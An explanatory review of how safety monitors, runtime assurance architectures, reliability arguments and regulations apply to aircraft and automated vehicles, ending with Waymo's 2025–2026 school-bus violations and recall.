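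The chain still saves reviewers work. Suppose a company has 50 monitors, each with 500 lines of generated C. Without a verifier, reviewers have to read 25,000 lines and reread much of that after each change. With one, they can read the 50 specifications, which should be shorter, and assess the trusted tools once for all the monitors. But the monitors then depend on the same tools, so one undetected error in the model of LLVM could invalidate all 50 proofs.

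CopilotVerifier's developers expect people to judge its evidence. An optional setting prints every proof goal with a plain description, its formula and the exact query sent to the solver. The paper sketches how to arrange these goals in a safety case for the thermostat, from the claim that the C code matches the specification down to claims about single values in the array. An auditor is unlikely to work through all 49 solver queries by hand. Checking that the goals together support the main claim, that the assumptions are true and that the team used the right versions of the tools would be more useful. The developers still have to work out with auditors what form of evidence the auditors would find convincing.

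The proof also gives auditors more reason to concentrate on the specification, because the code will reproduce any mistake in it. Copilot can also help check the specification by proving properties that a correct one should have. Goodloe lists three such properties for the test of whether a manoeuvre keeps two aircraft apart, and reports that a solver proved them.

The first is that the test gives the same result from either aircraft's point of view, which is a sensible check. The second, as printed, has the form "if A and B, then A", which is true of any test, so proving it provides no assurance. The intended conclusion was probably about the sum of two velocities, which would matter when both aircraft manoeuvre.

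The third property is that a manoeuvre can pass the test for only one choice of side, ε = 1 or ε = −1. This is false when the aircraft are flying directly apart. With s = (2000, 0) and v = (40, 0), s·v is 80,000 and det(s, v) is 0, so the manoeuvre passes for both values of ε. Either the solver used an assumption that the paper doesn't print, or it proved a different property, and an auditor would have to find out which.

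## How much safety can be claimed for a monitored system?

How often a monitored aircraft will fail depends on how often the monitored function goes wrong, whether the monitor detects it, and what happens after the alarm. A proof that the monitor's code matches its specification is not enough to establish that rate. For a failure that could be catastrophic, a certifier needs grounds to believe that the function, the monitor and the response to the alarm together fail less than about once in a billion flight hours.

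### A simple function in reserve

Runtime assurance is an architecture in which, if a complex function stops working properly, a monitor can switch control to a simpler, trusted one that engineers understand thoroughly. It grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In 2001, Lui Sha described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

The complex function being monitored can even be a human pilot. In May 2016, an automatic system pulled a military jet out of a dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, after an instructor made three increasingly desperate radio calls to its pilot.

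The standards body ASTM International published a standard for this architecture, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain a late draft of the revision, which some of them helped to write. The design has five parts:

- The complex function does the job, but nobody can produce enough evidence that it always works. It might be a neural network, or a car component that lacks the paperwork aviation requires.
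- The input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted parts use it.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, either in the complex function's output or in the behaviour of the whole aircraft.
- The switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, often with lower performance.

The monitor, input manager, switch and recovery function must all have the integrity level that the job demands, while the complex function may have a lower level or none. An error in the complex function does harm only if these trusted parts fail to stop it, but there is no further safeguard against errors in the trusted parts themselves. The arrangement therefore saves work only if the trusted parts are much simpler than the complex function.

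The monitor also has to intervene early enough. Suppose a drone flies at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. If the monitor and switch take half a second to respond and the recovery function brakes at 4 m/s², the drone covers 10 m before it starts to brake and 50 m while braking. So the monitor has to intervene at least 60 m from the boundary, plus a margin for wind and position errors. The designers also need a rule for handing control back, or the complex function may immediately steer the drone towards the boundary again.

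At every point where the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to deal with it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as the system's coverage. If an advanced landing controller can handle winds of 15 m/s but the simple recovery controller can handle only 10 m/s, the aircraft has to stay on the ground in winds above 10 m/s.

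Some designs don't need a separate recovery function. In the collision-avoidance system that Torens and colleagues propose, the monitor restricts the system's warnings and manoeuvres, for example by allowing only horizontal ones. This works because the system supplements a pilot in good visibility, so it can safely do less. The same approach wouldn't be enough for an air taxi's flight controls, which have to keep working throughout the flight.

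Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of runtime assurance on small drones. The risk-mitigation software ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could carry out an emergency response automatically or through the pilot.

### How much assurance work it saves

NASA and the FAA funded a study of whether runtime assurance could replace some conventional development work. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) compares two plans for developing the control system of a hypothetical electric air taxi by counting the assurance activities in each. The first plan assures all the software conventionally. The second gives the advanced automatic landing software a low integrity level and puts a monitor, a switch and simpler control software around it.

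| Activities | Conventional | Runtime assurance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, for the small-aeroplane rules | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Software, for stricter rules | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |
| Aircraft and systems, in either case | 110 | 110 | None |

Even these small savings may be overstated, because the count gives every activity equal weight and Peterson and colleagues expect that defining the monitor's safety boundaries will take substantial effort. They recommend further research on how to confirm that the boundaries are right for the aircraft.

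The larger benefit comes when the company updates the landing software, because it can leave the monitor unchanged. In one hypothetical case, this reduced the work by up to a factor of seven. That would suit a company that expects to improve its software every few months. The saving depends on the old boundaries still being right for the new software, which someone would have to check.

The study's recovery function also relies on a highly trained pilot, who takes over with less automation when the monitor intervenes. But the air-taxi companies want the automation so that they can eventually employ pilots with minimal training. Those pilots couldn't take over safely, so the advanced software itself would need certification. Peterson and colleagues suggest that data from years of monitored flights could help certify it.

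### What failure-free hours can show

Flight data helps less than one might hope. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand failure-free hours support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.003 per hour, which is three million times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours, the system would have to run for three billion hours without failing. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 10,000 years to fly that many hours.

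In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby calculates that testing a single system would take 114,000 years, or one billion hours, and by the same formula this would give only 63% confidence. He considers it feasible to measure failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, meaning each time a protection system has to act. This is a little better than the limit of 10⁻³ he gave in 2007, but still far short of what aircraft need.

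Even the 3/n rule assumes that the hours resemble future use and that no failure goes undetected. Often a monitor detects the failures, and if its rule is wrong, a record of no violations may include failures that the rule doesn't cover. After a software update, the earlier hours may no longer count.

### Multiplying two small numbers

If nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion directly, the obvious alternative is to combine two claims that are each easier to support. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows when this is legitimate. The problem arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, so the requirement was that it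 fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was much simpler and used no software.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems, or "channels", usually gives the wrong probability that both fail, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, and multiplying gives one in a million for both. But even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, which is one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

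Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by making a different kind of claim about the simple channel. They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
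2. An imperfect B might still handle most demands, but assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. Once pA and pB are known, these two events are independent, so the probability is at most pA × pB.

The third step works because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, and whether B contains a dangerous fault is settled before the demand arrives. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail but doesn't change whether B has a fault. By contrast, whether A fails and whether B fails both depend on how hard the demand is.

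For example, if A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for A, but the figure for B has to come from B's simplicity and from evidence such as a proof.

The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the protection system never fails from a design fault and a 1% chance that it fails on as many as one demand in 1,000. Either every copy of the design has the fault or none does, so building more copies doesn't average out the risk. On the other hand, a 99% chance of perfection means at least a 99% chance of no failures over any period, which no realistic amount of testing could establish.

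### When the two estimates are linked

An assessor can only estimate pA and pB, and doubts about one may affect the estimate of the other. If A fails several times in testing, the assessor may suspect that the company misunderstood the problem and lose confidence in B as well.

Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the company is good or poor at this kind of work, with these values:

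| | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good company | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0000004 |
| Poor company | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 0.0000324 |
| Average | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000164 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, but the average of the products is 64% higher. A stronger link would make the difference larger.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a shared part. They put these into a separate probability, C, and assume that if a common fault exists, the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes

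C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the case without a common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends going no lower for common faults. With PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

C soon limits how far the total can fall. If both channels improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still just over 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby accept that one could read this as a warning against any claim of extremely high reliability.

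Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a method that needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

However, the remaining doubt about a claim can matter more than the claim itself. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) considers an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². The product of these bounds is 10⁻⁷, but the average failure probability could be as high as 0.05, because in the remaining 5% of cases both channels might fail on every demand. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 10⁻¹, the highest possible average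 falls by a factor of about 10,000, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. This improvement requires complete certainty about both of the additional bounds.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

An aircraft's monitor differs from a reactor's second channel because it can't put the aircraft into a safe state by itself. It raises an alarm, and something else has to respond. Littlewood and Rushby extend their bound to this case by using failures per hour:

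missed failures ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁

false alarms ≤ M₂ + FB × PB₂

FA is the rate at which the complex function fails dangerously. PB₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that makes it miss failures, and PB₂ is the probability that it has a fault that causes false alarms. FB is the rate of false alarms if the monitor has a fault that causes them. M₁ and M₂ cover whatever the monitor shares with the complex function, such as a sensor.

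Aviation guidelines suggest that a Level C function with a Level A monitor can be used where Level A is required, and these formulas show what that takes. Rushby associates Level C with about 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹, PB₁ has to be 10⁻⁴, the most optimistic value in the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, and M₁ has to be well below 10⁻⁹. If the monitor and the function share a sensor that fails dangerously once in ten million hours, the failure rate is 100 times too high even with a perfect monitor.

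The formula for missed failures also assumes a failure is dealt with once the alarm sounds. The table adds a recovery function that fails once in every 1,000 uses, with a more modest value of 10⁻³ for PB₁. For false alarms, FB and PB₂ are both 10⁻³, and nothing is shared.

| Event | Rate per hour |
|---|---|
| The complex function fails dangerously | 10⁻⁵ |
| It fails and the monitor misses it | 10⁻⁸ |
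| The monitor detects the failure but recovery fails | 10⁻⁸ |
| The monitor raises a false alarm | 10⁻⁶ |
| Recovery fails after a false alarm | 10⁻⁹ |

The monitored system is about 500 times safer than the complex function alone, but it still fails about 20 times as often as the target allows. False alarms alone would cause as many failures as the target allows, because each one transfers control from a working function to one that might not work. If testing hasn't shown that false alarms are rare, Littlewood and Rushby would want PB₂ to be around 10⁻⁶ unless the consequences of a false alarm are mild.

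They also argue that an aircraft monitor doesn't need the allowance C, because a simple rule from the safety case is so different from the detailed requirements of the complex function. This seems optimistic, because both come from people's understanding of the same hazards, so a hazard that nobody thought of is missing from both.

### The cost of a false alarm on Flight 903

In 1997, the displays on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went blank during an upset. The plane had slowed too much after descending to 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. It stalled and rolled from side to side before the crew regained control at about 13,000 feet. One of the 165 people on board was seriously injured.

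According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), the computers that drive the main displays reset and tested themselves for several seconds whenever a value changed suspiciously fast, as the roll angle did here. The captain said that the displays disappeared for "2 to 3 seconds", leaving only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

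The false alarm didn't cause the upset. NTSB Reports (1997), a website that republishes the official records, gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and then to recover properly from the stall. There is also no proof that the blank displays made the recovery worse. But the check was likely to raise a false alarm in the conditions where pilots most needed their displays. Multiplying an average false-alarm rate by the average harm per false alarm would hide this link between when false alarms occur and how much harm they can do.

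Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor correctly followed its rule, which was to treat a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty equipment. Even a proof that the code was flawless would not have prevented the reset. They therefore separate the monitor's perfection from the quality of its rule. How well the rule indicates a fault varies with the situation, so the rule needs its own measure of reliability.

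Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but let more bad data through. The Safety Board wanted Airbus to change the software so that an upset could no longer trigger a reset, and wanted pilots told about the problem in the meantime. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better monitor was possible with the information available, and suggest changing the design instead. For example, the sender could attach a checksum (a short number calculated from the data) to each message. The displays could then detect data corrupted in transit without judging whether a roll rate was plausible, although a checksum wouldn't reveal a faulty sensor.

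The same reasoning supports a monitor on the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in 2005. The monitor Littlewood and Rushby suggest would check how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem early in the flight. A false alarm would only make the pilots work through a troubleshooting procedure, so even a modest probability of perfection would be useful.

### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

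Even if the rest of the calculation is right, pB can be wrong. It must include the chance that the monitor's specification is wrong, because a monitor that perfectly implements a bad rule can still miss a dangerous failure. For example, the published bearing rule had its alarm reversed. A proof that the code matched that rule would have succeeded, but the true value of pB would have been 1.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and no failures in testing. They concede that "there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". An assessor has to judge how much the proof covers, whether the tools are sound and whether the specification captures the safety requirements.

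The 3/n rule also limits attempts to check such a judgement against past monitors. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of monitors developed in a certain way are imperfect would require about 300 of them, all perfect. A bound of 10⁻⁴ would require about 30,000. Nobody could be sure that they were all perfect, because a fault may stay hidden for decades.

Aviation's safety record doesn't show how much of the safety comes from software development standards and how much from testing. Writing before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby offered two explanations for why software had never caused an airliner to crash. Level A development might produce software with less than a 10⁻⁹ chance of being imperfect. Or it might achieve only 10⁻⁴, with extensive testing of complete aircraft contributing another factor of 10⁻³. He didn't know which was right. If the second explanation is right, a company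 that relied on the development standard and cut back on testing would lose much of the safety without noticing.

Other methods share this difficulty. In *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) write that it is hard to assess how well runtime monitoring, formal methods and testing work for increasingly autonomous aircraft. They propose a new concept, "assurance efficacy", to address this problem.

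### Nearly perfect instead of perfect

A long run without failure may not justify an assessor in being more confident that B is perfect, because a program that fails once in a trillion demands could produce the same record. Zhao and colleagues found in earlier work that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes need not make it any more likely that a program is perfect.

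Their solution is to ask for less. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below some tiny number ε. If pB now means the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

Setting ε to zero gives the original result. The first term covers the small chance that even a quasi-perfect B fails. For a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that B never fails. But the bound for the system would then be about 10⁻⁴ or worse, so a claim of 10⁻⁵ requires a smaller ε.

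With quasi-perfection, successful tests do count as evidence. The table shows upper limits that Zhao and colleagues calculated for pB, with ε set to one in a million. The limits depend on the assessor's belief about how many programs developed in the same way are perfect. The 22% is loosely based on an old experiment in which 6 of 27 versions of a program never failed in extensive tests.

| Demands without failure | If at least 22% are perfect | If at least 90% are perfect |
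|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

In the 22% column, testing makes little difference until there have been millions of demands, and by then the argument is hardly needed because the tests alone give a stronger bound. By the 3/n rule, ten million successes support a failure probability of no more than 3 × 10⁻⁷ for B, and the system can't fail more often than B does. Zhao and colleagues' bound for the system at that point, with pA below 10⁻⁴, is about 10⁻⁶.

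The 90% column is more useful. After only 1,000 successful demands, the bound for the system is 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, whereas testing B alone would support a bound no lower than 0.003. But the system's bound was already 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ after the first demand, so most of the improvement comes from the figure for pA and the belief that at least nine in ten such programs are perfect. Somebody has to justify that belief before the tests begin.

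## What do regulators accept, and can runtime data keep an approval valid?

For cars and aircraft, a regulator usually decides whether to accept a company's belief that at least nine in ten of its programs are perfect. The newest international rules for driverless vehicles require an audit, a safety case, tests, and data from vehicles in use.

### The UN rules agreed in 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations, adopted rules for automated driving systems. The rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

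The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The other version is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The law firm Sidley notes in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that this version takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

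Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation becomes law unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

A manufacturer has four main duties:

- Run a safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling hazards throughout a vehicle's life. UN News (2026) reports that it must be an audited one.
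- Write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
- Test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulators have to meet criteria for credibility.
- Monitor vehicles in service and report on their safety.

The proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires all four, so a manufacturer can't offer excellent monitoring data in place of an audit. The two could hardly replace each other anyway, because no service data exists when the first vehicle needs approval, and a safety case written then can't include what happens afterwards.

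In March 2026, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A pass/fail rule might require a car to stop for a dummy pedestrian in ten runs out of ten, and a laboratory could check that with far less judgement than it takes to decide whether a safety case is convincing. The new rules therefore require more automatically collected data than traditional vehicle testing, but they depend more on the people who assess it.

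Those people may disagree, as the safety experts who scored machine-written defeaters did. The UN working groups have tried to limit such disagreement with a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a table that puts the regulation's text beside explanations and examples. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that a version went to WP.29's session of 16–20 November 2026. The groups left some questions for later, including system updates, their thresholds and how in-service monitoring should work in practice, according to a May list in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Whether an approval can stay valid after a software update depends largely on the answers.

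### Other rules for cars and aircraft

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the European Union's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The current text dates from 24 March 2026. An approval authority assesses the design and the manufacturer's safety management, and tests the vehicle. The manufacturer must then report on vehicles in service.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, the government monitors the vehicles' general performance, and inspectors can investigate incidents. Withholding safety information can be a crime. If such a law had applied to Cruise, its staff would have had a strong reason to mention the dragging in their briefings. The government planned to fully implement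 the Act in the second half of 2027.

The US government does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates if it suspects a defect. A standing order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN working group. The paper's potential chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

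China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Aviation regulators approve a design before it carries passengers and then monitor its safety record in service. Manufacturers must report certain failures, and the FAA can order changes, as it did for the Boeing 787's generators. For machine learning, the FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those that keep learning in use. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so evidence collected earlier is still about the model in use. EASA also expects applicants to collect data in service for a continuing safety assessment.

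A developer can propose runtime assurance, as in ASTM F3269, but the regulator still has to accept the whole arrangement. Schumann and colleagues took a similar view of software health management, in which an aircraft diagnoses its own software faults in flight. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* cites their conclusion that it can add a layer of safety but isn't a suitable replacement for verification or certification.

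| Rules | Duties that fall to people | Role of data from vehicles in use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Audit the safety management system, assess the safety case, judge whether the tests are credible | Continuous monitoring and reports to authorities |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Assess the design and safety management, test the vehicle | Reports after approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorise vehicles, investigate incidents | Monitoring of general performance |
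| US federal rules for cars | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; NHTSA investigates suspected defects | Crash reports, and other data when NHTSA demands it |
| FAA and EASA | Approve the design and the evidence behind it | Failure reports and continuing safety assessment |

In every row, people use the data to make the decision. None of these rules lets a monitor's output grant an approval by itself.

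### Tying data to a claim

Even millions of hours of runtime data can't show whether a safety case is still true unless someone has decided in advance which claim each measurement could refute. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, does this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim. For example, the average distance between software faults becomes an indicator only once someone names the claim that a bad value would undermine.

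Suppose a safety case claims that a driverless car stays still for a school bus with its stop arm out. The indicator could be the share of stopped buses that cars pass illegally, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, a rate exactly at the threshold would produce 1.5 illegal passes in three weeks on average. If six happen instead, the chance of seeing at least that many at the threshold rate is

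1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2! + 1.5³/3! + 1.5⁴/4! + 1.5⁵/5!) ≈ 0.0045

That is about 1 in 220, so the company should reopen the claim. A single pass in the first week would be much weaker evidence, because the chance of at least one at the threshold rate is 39%. With children crossing the road, the company might reasonably investigate a single pass anyway, so arithmetic alone can't determine where to put the threshold.

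An indicator can also track whether an assumption in the safety case still holds, which may give a warning before anything dangerous happens. For example, if the safety case assumes that remote staff answer a car's questions correctly 999 times in 1,000, a second person can check a sample of their answers every week.

Software updates are harder to handle because the old data comes from a different program. By the 3/n rule, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 5,000 encounters a week, that takes six weeks. A company that changes the relevant software every month could never make that claim unless it could argue that some of the old evidence still applied.

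### A safety case that updates itself

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes a way to keep that argument up to date. Its example is a small wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must avoid forbidden areas and end the mission if its battery runs low.

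A separate safety controller has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot drives at full speed. If the radiation exceeds a threshold R₁, the controller switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. If it exceeds a higher threshold R₂, the controller switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, in which the robot stops and waits for someone to fetch it. In the last two modes, the controller ignores commands from the operator.

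Two tools analyse this design before deployment. RoboChart describes the controller as a set of states, and a model checker explored 209 states and 415 transitions to show that the safety controller never gets stuck and always behaves predictably. PRISM adds chance events such as radiation spikes and calculates, for example, the probability that the robot finishes its patrol.

The safety case is a diagram of claims and evidence, and engineers attach machine-readable labels to individual claims. One label names the monitor that checks an assumption behind the claim. If the monitor detects a violation, the claim's status changes to "reopened" and the runtime log is attached to it. Another label sets a minimum confidence score, for example 0.95. The score changes as evidence arrives, and the claim reopens for review if the score drops below the minimum.

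After a software update, the framework would use the links between claims and evidence to classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. It would also label each claim with an estimate of the work needed to renew its evidence. A computer could rerun the proofs that take little work, while people redo the most critical or labor-intensive work.

Most of this is still a design. The working part is a program that connects PRISM to the safety case.

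| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Rerun PRISM when someone saves a file of properties | Automatic |
| Rebuild the part of the argument that rests on PRISM's results | Automatic |
| Link RoboChart's results to the argument | A person |
| Attach monitors, thresholds and cost estimates to claims | A person |
| Reopen claims when a monitor detects a violation | Automatic in the design, but future work |
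| Work out which claims a software update affects | Automatic in the design, but future work |
| Renew the evidence for the most critical claims | A person, even in the finished design |

As the paper describes it, the automatic step runs when someone saves the file of properties, but not when someone saves the file containing the robot model. If an engineer raises the assumed chance of entering a forbidden area and saves only the model, the argument may still show the old probability.

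The properties themselves also need a reader. One has the description "warning-level radiation always triggers entry into Caution mode", but its formula amounts to

F (radiation is at warning level ∧ mode is Caution)

This formula requires the two conditions to coincide at least once, but the English sentence needs a formula about every warning. A controller that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy the formula. A patrol that never met warning-level radiation would violate it, even though the controller had done nothing wrong. The program would copy either result into the safety case and rerun the same formula after every change.

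A person also has to decide what the robot should do in dangerous radiation, because the tools can prove that it stops but can't show whether stopping is better than leaving. In the model the robot halts, but the paper's discussion of regulation describes the same mode as "immediate withdrawal". Stopping protects people from a robot that might drive somewhere worse, while leaving would reduce radiation damage to its electronics.

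In their joint principles for AI, nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States also ask for safety documents that are updated as the system changes. So regulators want something like this framework, but the parts that would use runtime data have not been built yet.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

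Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with NHTSA, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road.

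An automatic impact analysis would have had to link a change in prediction to a claim about school buses. It could do that only if someone had recorded that the claim depended on those predictions, but the feature had caused no such trouble before.

Several groups detected the violations, mostly independently of each other.

| Date | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then passed its stop arm | Waymo's field monitoring |
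| 22 September 2025 | A car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off | News reports |
| By 20 November 2025 | 19 violations in Austin, Texas | The school district, whose buses carry cameras |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passed a bus that was loading children | Video evidence and a federal investigation |

Waymo's filing doesn't give the location of the event its monitoring found, so it may or may not be the one in Atlanta. Waymo only later identified it as the first of its kind. In October, its engineers analysed a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. The filing doesn't give the exact date, so it is unclear whether this happened before NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one report at that point, from the media, and none from the manufacturer. NHTSA still thought other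 incidents were very likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's own data was therefore good enough to reveal the problem and explain it within weeks. But the regulator first acted on a video someone else published. The standing order covers crashes, so it doesn't apply when a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

### A recall after the repair

Waymo decided on 30 October to install a correction without waiting for its next regular release, and it updated the cars gradually between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and the company filed it on 10 December.

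When an ordinary car is recalled, the manufacturer asks owners to bring it in. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and had finished updating them 23 days before it filed the recall, so the recall led to no further changes to the cars. But it created a public record of the cause, remedy and completion date, which outsiders could then compare with what happened.

The Austin school district counted five incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to the district's letter of 20 November, reported by Republic World (2025). Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, since some of the cars may not have received it yet. An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because every car had the fix by then. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and the AI Incident Database reproduces a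 report that the company refused. By late January, the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

The incident on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, one of them following the Waymo car.

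A simple monitor could probably have caught the fault from the August release, because in those cases the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield. The monitor's rule would be that a car must not move past a bus while the car's sensors show the stop arm extended. On 12 January, a monitor that accepted the assistant's answer would have found no violation, because its input would have shown no active signals. The cameras on the bus still recorded the violation because they didn't depend on Waymo's sensors or staff.

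### What NHTSA was still asking in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, says most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

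This doesn't show that the fix made no difference. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year had passed since then. Suppose there were 30 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 35 weeks of school. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by almost half. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the real numbers aren't public. The size of the fleet and the number of buses it meets have probably changed too.

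Waymo's defence has a similar weakness. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, reports that the company says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. In its recall filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but Austin's schools alone had documented 19 violations by then.

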